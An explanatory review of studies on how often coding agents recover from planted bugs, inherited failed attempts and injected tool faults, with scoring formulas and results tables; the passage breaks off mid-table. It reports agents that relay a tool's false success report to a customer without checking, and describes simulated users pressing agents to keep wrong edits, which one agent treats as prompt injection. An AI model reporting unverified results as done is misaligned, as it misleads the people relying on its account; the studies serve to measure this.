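# How often coding agents recover from planted bugs and corrupted repositories

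## What a coding agent's run consists of and what recovery means

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it submits its work. Developers give these agents bug reports and feature requests. Researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are collections of automatically scored tasks. In most benchmarks, the agent starts from an untouched copy of the code and works undisturbed. In a smaller and newer group of studies, researchers deliberately put a wrong edit into the code halfway through, start the agent from somebody else's failed attempt, or break its tools. They then count how often the agent still finishes the task, which is usually called recovery.

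Agents also encounter other people's edits in ordinary use. In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) found that 59.0% of the real coding-agent sessions in a published dataset contain code changes attributed to the user. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe another case, in which a user returns in a new session to work that an earlier agent wrongly declared finished, and the new agent has to continue from there.

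### One run, from issue to patch

In an invented example, a small Python library has a function, `page_count(items, size)`, that works out how many pages a list of search results fills. It divides and rounds down (`items // size` in Python). At 20 results to a page, it correctly returns 5 for 100 results, but it also returns 5 for 101, so the last result never appears on screen. A user files an issue on the project's website saying that the last page of results is missing.

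The agent receives the issue and a copy of the repository, the folder that holds the project's code and its history. A language model only produces text, so a program called the harness connects it to the computer. The harness supplies the instructions, runs each command the model writes, returns the output to the model, and ends the run when it reaches a limit on steps, time or money. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) built an early harness, *SWE-agent*, in which the model writes a short thought and one command at each step and sees the result before it writes the next.

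A competent run on the page bug might go like this. The agent searches the code for "page" and opens the file that contains `page_count`. It writes a short script that prints `page_count(101, 20)` and gets 5, which reproduces the bug. It changes the line to `math.ceil(items / size)`, which rounds up, and adds `import math` at the top of the file. The script now prints 6. The agent runs the project's own tests, sees no failures and submits. The harness collects the difference between the old and new files as the patch.

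Tan and colleagues write such a run as a trajectory, $\tau = ((a_1, o_1), \ldots, (a_T, o_T))$. Each $a_t$ is a command to read, edit or test, and each $o_t$ is what the agent observed afterwards. The run ends with a final repository state.

Real runs have had roughly this shape for some time. When Yang and colleagues looked at the tasks that GPT-4 Turbo solved in 2024, every run began by either creating a file to reproduce the problem or searching, and from the fifth turn onwards the most common actions were editing and running code. These runs took a median of 12 steps. Newer models in other harnesses often take many more. Tan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 24.5 model calls per task and Kimi K2.6 averaged 62.5 when working undisturbed on fairly small bugs. The failed attempts that Li and colleagues collected on larger jobs had a median of 134 steps. In a run that long,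 an agent can build a hundred later steps on an early mistake.

### Two groups of tests

After the agent submits, the evaluators run tests that it never saw. The standard way of choosing these tests comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from 12 popular Python projects. It kept the 2,294 that the projects had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's test files. The researchers ran the tests from each pull request twice, once without the fix and once with it. Tests that failed without the fix and passed with it are called fail-to-pass tests, and they check whether the issue is gone. Tests that passed both times are called pass-to-pass tests, and they check that the fix has not broken something that used to work.

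Each SWE-bench task has at least one fail-to-pass test, and a median of 51 further tests check existing behaviour. A task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes.

The page bug shows why scoring needs both kinds of test. Suppose the fail-to-pass test requires `page_count(101, 20)` to equal 6, and the pass-to-pass test requires `page_count(100, 20)` to equal 5. An agent might write `items // size + 1`. That gives 6 for 101 results, so the first test now passes. It also gives 6 for 100 results, which adds an empty page at the end, so the second test now fails and the run scores zero.

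The tests already in the repository are a weaker check. Developers wrote them before anyone fixed the issue, and a bug can survive for years in a project whose tests all pass. If no test in the invented library calls `page_count`, the whole suite passes on the original bug, the correct fix and the hasty one, so an agent can't tell from a passing run whether its change worked.

Hidden tests can be faulty. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a scikit-learn task whose hidden test requires a warning with one exact wording, although the issue never mentions a warning. An agent that fails this test may have recovered from every problem it could have known about.

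### Four source benchmarks

Most recovery studies borrow their tasks from existing benchmarks and add the damage themselves. Four of these benchmarks come up again and again.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 SWE-bench tasks that passed a review by professional developers, who looked for vague issue descriptions and tests that reject valid solutions. The repairs are small, with reference solutions averaging 13.3 changed lines in Tan and colleagues' comparison. The benchmark is ageing, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed".

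*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 tasks from 41 actively maintained repositories, some of them private code bought from startups. It excludes trivial edits, and its reference solutions average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files.

DeepSWE contains 113 long engineering tasks. Tan and colleagues used 25 of them, which require 730.2 changed lines on average across about seven files. Li and colleagues drew on 90, which span 74 repositories and five programming languages.

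Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks go beyond repository work and include compiling software, configuring systems and training models. Each task has an instruction, a container (an isolated, reproducible computing environment), a test suite and a reference solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reports that the standard harness, Terminus 2, sends keystrokes to a terminal session that stays open for the whole run.

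Harnesses differ enough that a score reflects both the model and the harness. The SWE-bench website therefore has a "Bash Only" view, in which every model works in the same minimal environment, mini-SWE-agent.

### Where the state sits

Damage to a run is damage to its state, and the state is in several places at once.

The working tree is the set of project files as they currently are on disk, including edits not yet saved to the project's history. Git, the usual version-control program, stores that history separately as a series of commits, which are snapshots with an author and a message. Agents can read the history, and *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific AI model, describes changing the SWE-Bench Pro environment so that agents could not find the true fix in the git logs. Li and colleagues deliberately put an earlier agent's faulty changes into the working tree without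 committing them. The next agent can list the changed lines with `git diff`, but it finds no message explaining them. The command also cannot separate two people's uncommitted edits, so if someone alters a file that the agent has already edited, both changes appear as one.

The state also includes installed software, configuration and running processes. On Terminal-Bench, Li and colleagues saved the whole machine, including live processes. Some of their starting states contain running copies of QEMU, a program that emulates a complete computer. Restoring the project's files to an earlier commit does not affect those processes.

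Unlike the other parts of a run, the model's context is a record of the machine and not part of it. It contains the text the model receives at a given step, which is the instructions, its earlier commands and their output. Harnesses trim this text; SWE-agent, for example, shortens each observation older than the last five to a single line, partly to keep outdated views of files away from the model. Even with trimming, the context does not update automatically when a file changes. If the agent reads `page_count` at step 3 and someone changes the function at step 12, the context still holds the old version, or a one-line stub, until the agent opens the file again.

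### Noticing, locating, repairing, confirming

Suppose the agent has fixed the page bug and its script has printed 6. While it is updating the documentation, an experimenter replaces the corrected line with `items // size + 1` and deletes `import math`, which the new line doesn't need. The agent's script would miss this fault because it tests only the case of 101 results, for which the new line also gives 6. To recover, the agent has to notice that something is wrong, find the fault, repair it and confirm that the repair works, and it can fail at any of these steps.

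The agent may not notice the bug. Its context still shows the correct line and a successful check, so it may finish the documentation and submit. Or it may reopen the file, see the new line, find it plausible and leave it alone. To notice the bug, the agent has to recognize that the code is wrong, not just that it has changed.

The agent may notice a problem but look for the cause in the wrong place. For example, it tries the library on 100 results and finds an empty sixth page. It decides the fault is in the function that fetches each page and adds a condition there to hide empty pages. The screen now looks right, but `page_count(100, 20)` still returns 6 and the hidden test fails.

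A third agent goes to the right line and writes `round(items / size)`. This gives 5 for 100 results, but for 101 it rounds 5.05 down to 5, which reproduces the user's original bug.

In the last kind of failure, the agent restores `math.ceil(items / size)` but not the missing `math` import. Python raises an error only when something calls the function. The agent runs a test file for the page templates, which never calls the function, sees every test pass and submits code that crashes the first time something calls it.

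Tan and colleagues describe successful recovery in nearly the same terms: the agent opposes the bad edit, produces a correct fix and confirms it. Noticing and locating an error should be treated as separate steps because a model can be good at fixing errors but poor at finding them. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study of reasoning errors by Tyen and colleagues, which found that models are less reliable at locating errors than at correcting them once told where they are.

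An early measurement from Yang and colleagues incidentally isolates the repair step. Their harness ran a linter, a program that checks code for formal errors, on each edit. It discarded any edit that introduced a serious error and showed the model the error and the lines around it. The tool therefore detected the error and did most of the work of locating it. GPT-4 Turbo had at least one edit rejected in 51.7% of its 2,294 runs. An attempt at an edit had a 90.5% chance of succeeding eventually, but after a single rejection the chance fell to 57.2%. The model is long out of date, so the figures are weak evidence about current agents, but they show that repair can fail often even when software points to the error. A linter would not have caught the bug in `items // size + 1`, which is valid Python.

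### Why ordinary benchmark scores do not measure recovery

An ordinary benchmark scores each run as pass or fail based on its final state. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes that the official SWE-bench scoring treats a partial fix, a fix that breaks something else and the lack of a valid patch as the same failure. All the failed endings of the page bug would score zero, and so would an agent that never understood the issue. An agent that made no mistakes also gets the same pass as one that made six and corrected them.

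The clean start is also a problem because, as Li and colleagues argue, an agent that never encounters earlier work on its task cannot show whether it can finish such work. Two agents with equal scores may therefore differ widely in that ability.

If experimenters plant a fault, they know what it is and when it was introduced, and they can give the same fault to every agent. Agents also make their own mistakes in clean runs, but counting how many they correct would not compare them fairly, because a strong agent makes few mistakes, perhaps only on the hardest tasks, while a weak one makes many, including some that are easy to undo.

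Pujar, Ceka and colleagues (2025) called for a benchmark of this kind in *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks*, a survey of 68 works. They wrote that research on agents' errors had largely stopped at classifying them, and that nobody had built a concrete test of whether agents can recover from their own mistakes or fix injected ones. They proposed taking a simple standard agent on clean tasks and injecting errors of known categories. The benchmark would report the agent's best performance, its recovery rate for each category, and its delay, meaning the steps or seconds it needs to recover. On the page bug, such a benchmark would count the wrong formula and the missing import separately, and an agent that fixed both in two steps would score better on delay than one that took forty.

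The survey slightly overstated the gap. Recovery-Bench, a 2025 workshop paper, had already restarted agents from failed Terminal-Bench runs, although its faults were the earlier agent's own mistakes, not errors chosen by category. The 2026 studies by Tan and colleagues and by Li and colleagues both use the share of tasks solved as their main measure. Tan and colleagues also report how many model calls each agent makes with and without the planted edits. This is close to the delay measure called for in the survey, but it covers the whole run, not only the steps spent on recovery.

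## How faults are planted and how recovery is scored

Recovery studies differ in how researchers plant faults and in what they divide by to calculate the recovery rate, and both choices affect the result. An agent that copes well with an error message may do badly when a tool reports a success that never happened. For one model on one benchmark, the same runs give a recovery rate of 20.0%, 24.6% or 27.7%, depending on the formula.

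### Four ways to plant a fault

Experimenters can change files while the agent is working. In SWE-Touch, from *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a program watches the agent's commands and applies a small wrong edit when a command reads or changes the relevant code. A language model then messages the agent about the edit, in the voice of a user who made it and is sure it is right. The agent can see the edit by reopening the file, but nobody tells it that the edit is wrong. In one comparison, Tan and colleagues left out the message, so the agent had to discover the change from the files alone.

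Another method is to damage the project before the agent starts. Li and colleagues start the agent from an inherited state, meaning files or a whole machine that already contain a failed attempt at the same task. The agent receives the original request with no hint of the earlier attempt. It can find the changed code and any tests, documentation or notes that the earlier agent wrote inside the repository. On Terminal-Bench, it may also be able to read the old shell history. Some of these traces are misleading because the earlier agent's work often passes that agent's own checks.

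Experimenters can also take the record of a run that went wrong, execute its commands again in a fresh environment, and hand over to the agent being tested. How much that agent can observe depends on how much of the record they put in its context. If they include all of it, an agent working on the page bug could read that somebody wrote a new formula, checked it only on 101 results, and moved on. Li and colleagues mention three such studies: Recovery-Bench, which replays failed runs, and *Handoff Debt* and *Handoff Tax*, in which a new agent takes over an unfinished run with varying amounts of information about it. Li and colleagues replay old terminal commands to rebuild a machine, but they withhold the record from the new agent, so it sees only the rebuilt machine.

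The last method makes the agent's tools or environment fail and leaves its work alone. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, inject faults such as timeouts and error responses. An agent usually sees these failures directly, because the tool returns an error or nothing at all. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, plant less obvious faults in simulated customer-service tasks. In one, a tool reports that it changed a flight reservation but leaves the reservation as it was. The other three alter a single field in a record the agent looks up, such as a return date. A coding agent would face the same problem if its test command printed "all passed" without running any tests. The output would look normal, so the agent could only discover the fault by checking another way.

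### When repair is the stated task

In some benchmarks the experimenters tell the agent that the code is broken. *Breakpoint* (Hariharan, Girit and colleagues, 2025) has 930 repair tasks, made by damaging functions in 30 working Python repositories. In "remove" mode the experimenters delete the body of one function, tell the agent which one, and let it edit only that function. In "discovery" mode a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, writes a subtle bug into a function, using up to five rounds of test feedback to make it hard to find. The agent learns that a corruption exists and which tests fail because of it, but not where it is.

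An agent in discovery mode fails the task if it makes the tests pass without changing the corrupted function. This rule lets Hariharan and colleagues score finding the fault apart from fixing it:

$$P(\text{repaired}) = P(\text{found}) \times P(\text{repaired} \mid \text{found})$$

Once a model had found a corrupted function, it completed the repair in 59% to 92% of cases, depending on the model. Overall success was much lower, so finding the function was a large part of the difficulty. Success ranged from 55% on the easiest tasks to 0% when the experimenters corrupted four related functions at once. The models date from early 2025 or before, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents. The tasks were reasonable, since the researchers solved all eight of the ordinary ones they tried by hand, in 4 to 30 minutes each.

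Breakpoint does not test whether an agent notices a bug before searching for it. If the planted bug in the page-count library is `items // size + 1`, an agent in discovery mode starts with a list of failing tests, including the one for 100 results. An agent that hasn't been warned would have no such list, so a good score in discovery mode does not show that the agent would have noticed the bug unprompted. Li and colleagues make a similar distinction when they compare their benchmark with OmniCode and FeedbackEval, which give the agent faulty code along with explicit feedback from a compiler, tests or another model.

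### Checking that a planted edit does harm

An edit that looks wrong may be harmless, and one that looks harmless may solve the task by accident. Tan and colleagues therefore test each planted edit before using it. They run the fail-to-pass tests, the ones that check whether the reported issue is gone, on three versions of the repository. $R^-$ contains only the planted edit, $R^\star$ contains only the reference patch (the project's accepted fix), and $R^{-\star}$ contains both. Writing $V^F = 1$ when all the fail-to-pass tests pass, they require:

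$$V^F(R^-) = 0, \qquad V^F(R^\star) = 1, \qquad V^F(R^{-\star}) = 0$$

The page bug illustrates each condition. Suppose `page_count` begins with several lines of input checks, and the planted edit inserts `items = items - 1` among them, as a user might if they believed the results were numbered from zero. The fail-to-pass test requires 6 pages for 101 results.

With only the planted edit, the function computes `100 // 20` and returns 5, so the test fails as it should. With only the reference patch, it returns 6 and the test passes, which confirms that the task is solvable and the test environment works. With both, the function rounds 100/20 up to 5 and the test fails, so an agent has to remove the inserted line as well as correct the division.

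The hasty fix `items // size + 1` would not get through this check because it passes the fail-to-pass test. Only a pass-to-pass test catches it, and Tan and colleagues do not use those tests at this stage. Their edits therefore all leave the reported bug unfixed, and none represent fixes that break something else.

The condition on the combined version also doesn't cover every edit. Tan and colleagues produced 192 edits for 200 tasks. For 150 of the edits, the reference patch still applies on top and the combined code fails. The other 42 changed text that the reference patch expects to find, so the patch no longer applies cleanly and there is no combined version to test. This would happen, for example, if someone replaced the division line itself. An agent that rewrote this line as part of its normal work might remove the fault without noticing it.

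For the remaining eight tasks, they found no suitable edit and sent only messages. They also kept the 346 of 5,399 runs in which the scheduled edit never changed the files, for instance because the agent never opened the relevant code. Including these runs makes the measured harm somewhat smaller than the harm done by edits that did change the files.

Inserting an edit could hurt the agent by interrupting it, even if the edit is valid. To control for this, Tan and colleagues inserted small helpful edits from the reference patch. The average resolve rate of seven models changed by only 0.1 points.

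### Recovery rate, gap and conditional recovery rate

Let $N$ be the number of tasks. For task $i$, let $c_i$ be 1 if the agent solves it from a clean start, an original repository with no earlier attempt in it, and 0 if it does not. Let $r_i$ be the share of the agent's runs on task $i$ with a fault that end in success. Then:

$$\text{Clean} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_i \qquad \text{Recovery} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i r_i$$

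$$\text{Gap} = 100 \times (\text{Clean} - \text{Recovery}) \qquad \text{Conditional recovery} = \frac{\sum_i c_i\, r_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

The recovery rate is the ordinary resolve rate on runs with a fault. The gap is how many percentage points the resolve rate drops when the fault is added. The conditional recovery rate covers only tasks that the same agent solved without the fault, which excludes tasks that were too hard for it anyway.

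Li and colleagues use these formulas but report the conditional failure rate, which is 100% minus conditional recovery. Each task has up to three faulty starting states, and $r_i$ averages over them so that every task has the same weight. If an agent recovers from one of three states on one task and from the only state on another, its recovery rate is the average of 33.3% and 100%, or 66.7%. Weighting states equally would give two successes in four, or 50%.

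Li and colleagues' results for Gemini-3.8-Flash on 90 DeepSWE tasks show how the measures differ. The model solved 72.2% of the tasks (65) from a clean start and 20.0% (the equivalent of 18) from the inherited states, a gap of 52.2 points. The conditional recovery rate is the share of those 65 tasks on which the agent recovered. The reported conditional failure rate is 75.4%, so conditional recovery is 24.6%, or about 16 tasks. This rate is easy to confuse with the ratio of the two scores, 20.0 divided by 72.2, which is 27.7%.

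The ratio is higher because it includes successes on tasks that the agent had failed from a clean start. About 2 of the 18 successes came from those 25 tasks. The agent may have been unlucky in the clean run, or the inherited work may have helped it.

The gap can also make a weak agent look better than it is, because a low solve rate can't fall far. MiniMax M2.5 solved none of the 25 DeepSWE tasks that Tan and colleagues gave it, with or without planted edits. Its gap is zero, and its ratio and conditional rate are undefined because their denominators are zero.

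### Tasks lost and won by chance

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, turning off random sampling of the model's output where the provider allowed it. The same agent's outcomes still varied between runs. They score consistency on a task as $(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds in three of five runs scores 0.04. Consistency was low for all 15 models they tested.

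This matters for any measure that first selects the tasks an agent "can solve". Tan and colleagues count a task as solved if the agent succeeds in at least two of three runs. Take an agent that solves some task 70% of the time. The probability that it wins at least two runs of three is

$$3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 + 0.7^3 = 0.784$$

If the experimenters repeat the three runs without changing anything, the agent will succeed in fewer than two of them 21.6% of the time. About a fifth of such "solved" tasks would then appear to have failed because of a fault that nobody planted. This error is larger with only one run for each condition.

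| Chance of solving the task in one run | "Solved" tasks lost on a rerun, one run each time | "Solved" tasks lost on a rerun, two wins of three needed each time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50.0% |
| 70% | 30% | 21.6% |
| 90% | 10% | 2.8% |

Li and colleagues use one clean run per task, so part of their conditional failure rate must be chance. If $p$ is the agent's true probability of solving a task, the average probability that it solves a task again after solving it once is $E[p^2]/E[p]$, which is never less than $E[p]$, the clean score. Gemini-3.8-Flash has a clean score of 72.2%, so chance alone could produce a conditional failure rate of at most about 27.8%. The rate would be that high only if all tasks were equally difficult for the agent, which is unlikely. The reported rate is 75.4%, so most of it is not due to chance.

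The plain gap avoids this bias because it does not select tasks by their outcome. Lucky and unlucky clean runs cancel out on average, but they still add noise, so small gaps need careful interpretation. The usual remedy is to run the same tasks with and without the planted fault, then count how many go from solved to unsolved and how many go from unsolved to solved. If the fault made no difference, the two counts would be about equal.

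Tan and colleagues report these counts for nine models on 200 tasks, or 1,800 pairs. Their figures add up to 215 pairs that went from solved to unsolved when a conflicting edit was present and 71 that went from unsolved to solved, so the planted edits did harm overall. But for GPT 5.5 the counts were 8 and 7, which is what chance would produce. MiniMax M2.7 lost 34 tasks and gained 6, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven less than once in 100,000 tries.

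Pairing also makes the estimates more precise, as Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a technical review of how to evaluate and operate these systems. Some tasks are harder than others, and comparing each task with itself removes that variation. For MiniMax M2.7, the 34 losses and 6 gains amount to a fall of 14 points. The standard error of that fall is about 3.0 points, compared with about 4.5 if the two conditions had used different sets of 200 tasks.

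Paired comparisons still need repeated runs. With one run per condition, researchers can't tell whether a lost task was one the agent solves reliably or one it solves half the time. An additional set of clean runs would also help, because comparing it with the original clean runs would show how many tasks the agent loses even without a planted fault.

### When the agent never sees evidence against the fault

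Even a loss that is clearly not due to chance can have two explanations. The agent may have seen evidence that something was wrong and carried on regardless, or it may never have come across any. He et al. argue that fault-injection studies often fail to distinguish these cases, because the agent's own actions determine which evidence appears.

In the clearest case, a tool returns a message that it has changed a flight reservation when it hasn't, and the agent can discover this by looking up the reservation again. In the main set of runs, agents acted on the false message 101 times, for instance by telling the customer that the flight had been changed. In 17 of these runs, the agent had already looked up the unchanged reservation, so only these count as ignoring contrary evidence. In 27 it looked up the reservation only afterwards, and in 57 it never did.

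Models differed sharply in how often they checked the reservation before relying on the report. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in all 29 of its runs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in none of its 30. The experiment's design also affected the results. When He and colleagues removed a cue that prompted agents to read the reservation back, the number of runs in which agents did so fell from 61 of 115 to 18, and the number in which they accepted the false report rose from 76 to all 115.

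Excusing the 57 runs altogether would be too generous. He and his colleagues only used cases where they had found a permitted sequence of tool calls that would have revealed the contradiction in time, so those agents could have checked. Whether an agent fails to check or checks and disregards what it finds, the customer's flight isn't changed, but the remedy is different. An instruction to check may be all the first agent needs, but it would do little for the second.

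These were simulated airline calls, not coding tasks, and the timing had to be reconstructed from transcripts. Three reviewers labelled a sample of 120 runs, and a fourth settled disagreements. The automatic labels for whether the agent had relied on the fault matched the reviewers' labels in 111 of the 120.

The argument also applies to code, except that an agent can see the fault without recognizing it. An agent that opens the file and reads `items = items - 1` may think the line is deliberate. The bug shows when `page_count(101, 20)` returns 5 but the issue requires 6. A resolve rate doesn't record whether the agent ever ran that call, so researchers have to read the trajectories or search them for the point where such output appeared.

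The score also depends on when researchers measure. In 26 of the 27 runs where the contradiction came to light late, the agent no longer stood by the false report at the end. Such a late correction would count as a success under hidden tests if the agent also repaired the code before submitting. In customer service, the correction would come after the wrong message had already gone out.

### Retries that look like recovery

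Injected tool failures raise the question of who did the recovering. Rabanser and colleagues inject faults with a fixed probability of 0.2 on two benchmarks that are not about coding: GAIA, which consists of research-assistant tasks, and τ-bench, the source of the customer-service tasks that He and colleagues adapted. Their score is a ratio of accuracies, capped at 1:

$$R_{\text{fault}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\ 1\right)$$

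$\text{Acc}_0$ is accuracy without faults and $\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}$ is accuracy with them. Most models scored close to the maximum, and Rabanser and colleagues conclude that models handle genuine technical failures gracefully.

An agent can easily recover from a fault that occurs at random, without understanding what went wrong. If each call fails independently with probability 0.2, retrying a failed call works 80% of the time, and two retries are enough in 96% of cases. A permanently broken compiler or a missing package is harder to recover from, because the same command will fail every time.

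Retries can also come from the software around a tool, which often repeats failed requests automatically. In an experiment, the wrapper that injects the faults can do the same. Under the assumption above, even one automatic retry would keep four out of five faults from reaching the model. The accuracy ratio would then be high partly because of the wrapper, but a reader would credit the model. A study can separate the model's recovery from the wrapper's by logging which errors reached the model and counting recovery only in those cases.

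The cap introduces a smaller distortion. Suppose faults do not affect an agent, but by chance it scores 5% better with them in one comparison and 5% worse in another. The capped ratios are 1.00 and 0.95, which average 0.975, so the agent appears slightly fragile.

### Broken tests and remembered solutions

Recovery studies also inherit the flaws of the benchmarks they borrow from. Some hidden tests reject correct solutions, like the scikit-learn test that requires one exact warning, and a broken task can be impossible to solve. An agent fails such a task with or without a planted fault.

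Unsolvable tasks shrink the gap between the clean score and the recovery rate, but they don't change the ratio or the conditional rate. Suppose the Gemini-3.8-Flash scores came from a benchmark in which every task was sound, and someone then replaced a random tenth of the tasks with unsolvable ones. The clean score would fall from 72.2% to about 65.0% and the recovery rate from 20.0% to 18.0%. The gap would shrink from 52.2 to 47.0 points, though the agent is no better at recovering. The ratio would stay at 27.7%, and the conditional rate would not change because an unsolvable task never enters the solved set. Tan and colleagues used only 25 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, so a single unsolvable one can take four points off a score.

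Evidence from τ-bench fits this arithmetic. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues compared results with and without those tasks. Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy considerably but did not reliably improve the robustness scores, which are ratios.

Bad tests distort results more when researchers choose starting states from failed attempts. If 10 of 100 tasks have hidden tests that reject correct work, and an earlier agent fails those 10 and half of the other 90, it fails 55 tasks in total. The bad tasks make up 10% of the benchmark but 18% of the faulty starting states. In some of them the inherited work may be correct, and the new agent scores zero for leaving it unchanged. Li and colleagues guard against this by having two people review every candidate state and keep it only if the request and the hidden tests are consistent.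 The SWE-Touch validation offers less protection. It confirms that the reference patch passes, but that patch would pass the scikit-learn test because it contains the required wording.

Training contamination, where a model has seen a benchmark's solutions during training, has a less predictable effect. It is a concern for SWE-bench Verified, the basis of Tan and colleagues' main results, because the benchmark's tasks come from public projects with public fixes. The planted edits are new, so no model can have seen them, but a model may remember the accepted fix. It could write that fix over a planted edit on the same lines and appear to have recovered without comparing the two. Memory might also help most in the clean run, where the code matches the original project, and less once someone has altered the code. That would raise the clean score more than the recovery rate and exaggerate the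 gap between them. Final scores do not show which effect is stronger, and it may differ between models trained on different data.

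## Conflicting edits inserted while the agent works

In the main SWE-Touch experiment, Tan and colleagues ran nine models on 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks, three times undisturbed and three times with a wrong edit inserted during the run. The edit lowered the share of tasks solved by 7.7 points on average. The drop ranged from almost nothing for the strongest models to 16.5 points for the weakest.

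### Placing the edit

An agent could safely ignore an edit to irrelevant code, so Tan and colleagues first look for lines that matter to the task. They run three models (GPT 5.5, GLM 5.1 and MiniMax M2.7) on the undisturbed task and record which lines each one reads and changes. If $L(\text{Edit}(\tau))$ is the set of lines changed during run $\tau$, the core of the task is

$$C = \bigcap_{\tau:\ \text{Edit}(\tau) \neq \emptyset} L(\text{Edit}(\tau))$$

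The core is the set of lines that every run changed, leaving out runs that changed nothing. For example, if one model rewrites lines 10 to 14 in the page-count library, another rewrites lines 12 to 16, and a third changes only line 12, the core is line 12. If the runs have no changed lines in common, the core is the lines that all the runs read or, as a last resort, the lines that the accepted fix changes. Changed lines were enough to define the core for 174 of the 200 tasks.

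A separate agent, running on GPT 5.5, then writes the wrong edit. It sees the issue, the chosen lines, the tests and the accepted fix. It is told to make the kind of mistake a confident developer might make, such as writing a condition that is too narrow. It may not change tests or introduce syntax errors, missing imports or anything that crashes when the program loads, so an error message rarely reveals the edit. The edits average 7.0 changed lines, about half the size of the accepted fixes, and must pass the validation described in the previous section.

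During the scored run, the program that watches the agent's commands can apply the same edit up to three times, each time with a message that GPT-4o writes as a simulated user. In the first message, the user is friendly and asks the agent to build on the change. In the second, the user claims to have already checked the code, and in the third, the user insists that the agent stop reverting it.

The program places the edit by matching the surrounding lines, so it still applies if the agent has added code higher up in the file. If the agent has rewritten the target lines, the edit fails to apply and the agent receives only the message. The edit applied all three times in 4,426 of the 5,399 scored runs.

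### A correct fix with the wrong code left below it

Tan and colleagues publish one failed run for each model, next to a successful undisturbed run on the same task. Claude Opus 4.8's task comes from Django, a Python web framework. Django can put several copies of a form on one page and add a delete checkbox to each. The `can_delete_extra` setting controls whether blank forms for new entries also get the checkbox. Django also creates an empty template form, whose `index` is `None` because it has no position in the list. With the setting off, the code evaluates `index < initial_form_count` for this form, which raises an error because Python can't compare `None` with a number.

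The fix is to compare only when `index` has a value. Working undisturbed, Claude solved the task in five tool calls.

The planted edit adds a block just below the faulty condition. The block puts a delete checkbox on the template form if it doesn't already have one. Until the condition is fixed, Python raises the error before it reaches the block. After that, the block runs and adds a checkbox to a form that should not have one.

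The simulated user said the problem was solved and asked Claude to keep the code. Claude answered that it had found injected text in the command output and would check the code itself. It treated the message as a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. It then searched for the faulty line, found it unchanged and wrote the correct fix. The search printed only matching lines, so it would not have shown the new block below that line.

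Claude dismissed the next two messages in the same way and never removed the block. The final file contained the correct fix followed by three copies of the planted code. The second and third copies do nothing, because each one first checks whether the checkbox exists. Claude's test script showed a delete checkbox on the template form, and Claude took this to be the intended behaviour. The hidden tests failed.

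Claude doubted the false claim and found the bug's real cause, but it failed the task because it never dealt with the code that came with the claim.

### Results on 200 tasks

The table lists the models from smallest to largest loss. Retention is the conditional recovery rate, where a task counts as solved if at least two of three runs succeed.

| Model | Undisturbed | With wrong edits | Change in points | Retention |
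|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% | −1.3 | 95.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% | −1.8 | 96.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7% | 68.3% | −4.3 | 83.3% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2% | 70.3% | −4.8 | 90.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3% | 64.3% | −6.0 | 87.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7% | 66.2% | −9.5 | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% | −11.0 | 81.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% | −13.8 | 78.1% |
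| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% | −16.5 | 60.8% |

The two best models' losses were too small to distinguish from chance. GPT 5.5 lost and gained tasks about equally, as the previous section showed, and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 7 and gained 3. Chance also affects the retention column. Across all nine models, gains were about a third as large as losses, so perhaps a third of the lost tasks would have been lost even without a planted edit.

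Below the top two models, scores without the conflicting edits are a poor predictor of scores with them. MiniMax M2.7 fell from third place without the edits to eighth with them, going from 1.3 points ahead of Qwen 3.7 Max to 7.6 points behind.

Seven of the nine models made more calls and used more tokens when conflicting edits were inserted, but the extra work didn't reliably help. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 24.5 calls per task to 30.9 and lost little, while DeepSeek V4 Pro added 4.7 calls and lost 11 points. GPT 5.5 made slightly fewer calls than before.

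GPT 5.5 was one of the models tested, and it also helped choose the code regions, wrote the wrong edits, and later judged why runs failed. A model may more easily recognize the kinds of mistake it tends to write, which would inflate GPT 5.5's score. But Claude Opus 4.8 had no part in building the test and scored about the same, so this is unlikely to explain why the strongest models did well.

Claude lost only 1.8 points, but it also received fewer copies of the planted edit than other models. It often undid the edit with Git and rewrote the region, after which the program could not insert the edit again. Claude received fewer copies because it reacted well to the first one, so the 1.8-point loss does not measure how well it copes with three.

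### Longer tasks

Tan and colleagues repeated the test on 25 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 25 from DeepSWE, with two runs per condition and a limit of 500 steps. Agents working in large repositories may never open a particular region, so the researchers inserted three different edits on a schedule, at one quarter, one half and three quarters of the length of the same model's undisturbed run.

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro, undisturbed | With wrong edits | DeepSWE, undisturbed | With wrong edits |
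|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.0% | 68.0% | 56.0% | 46.0% |
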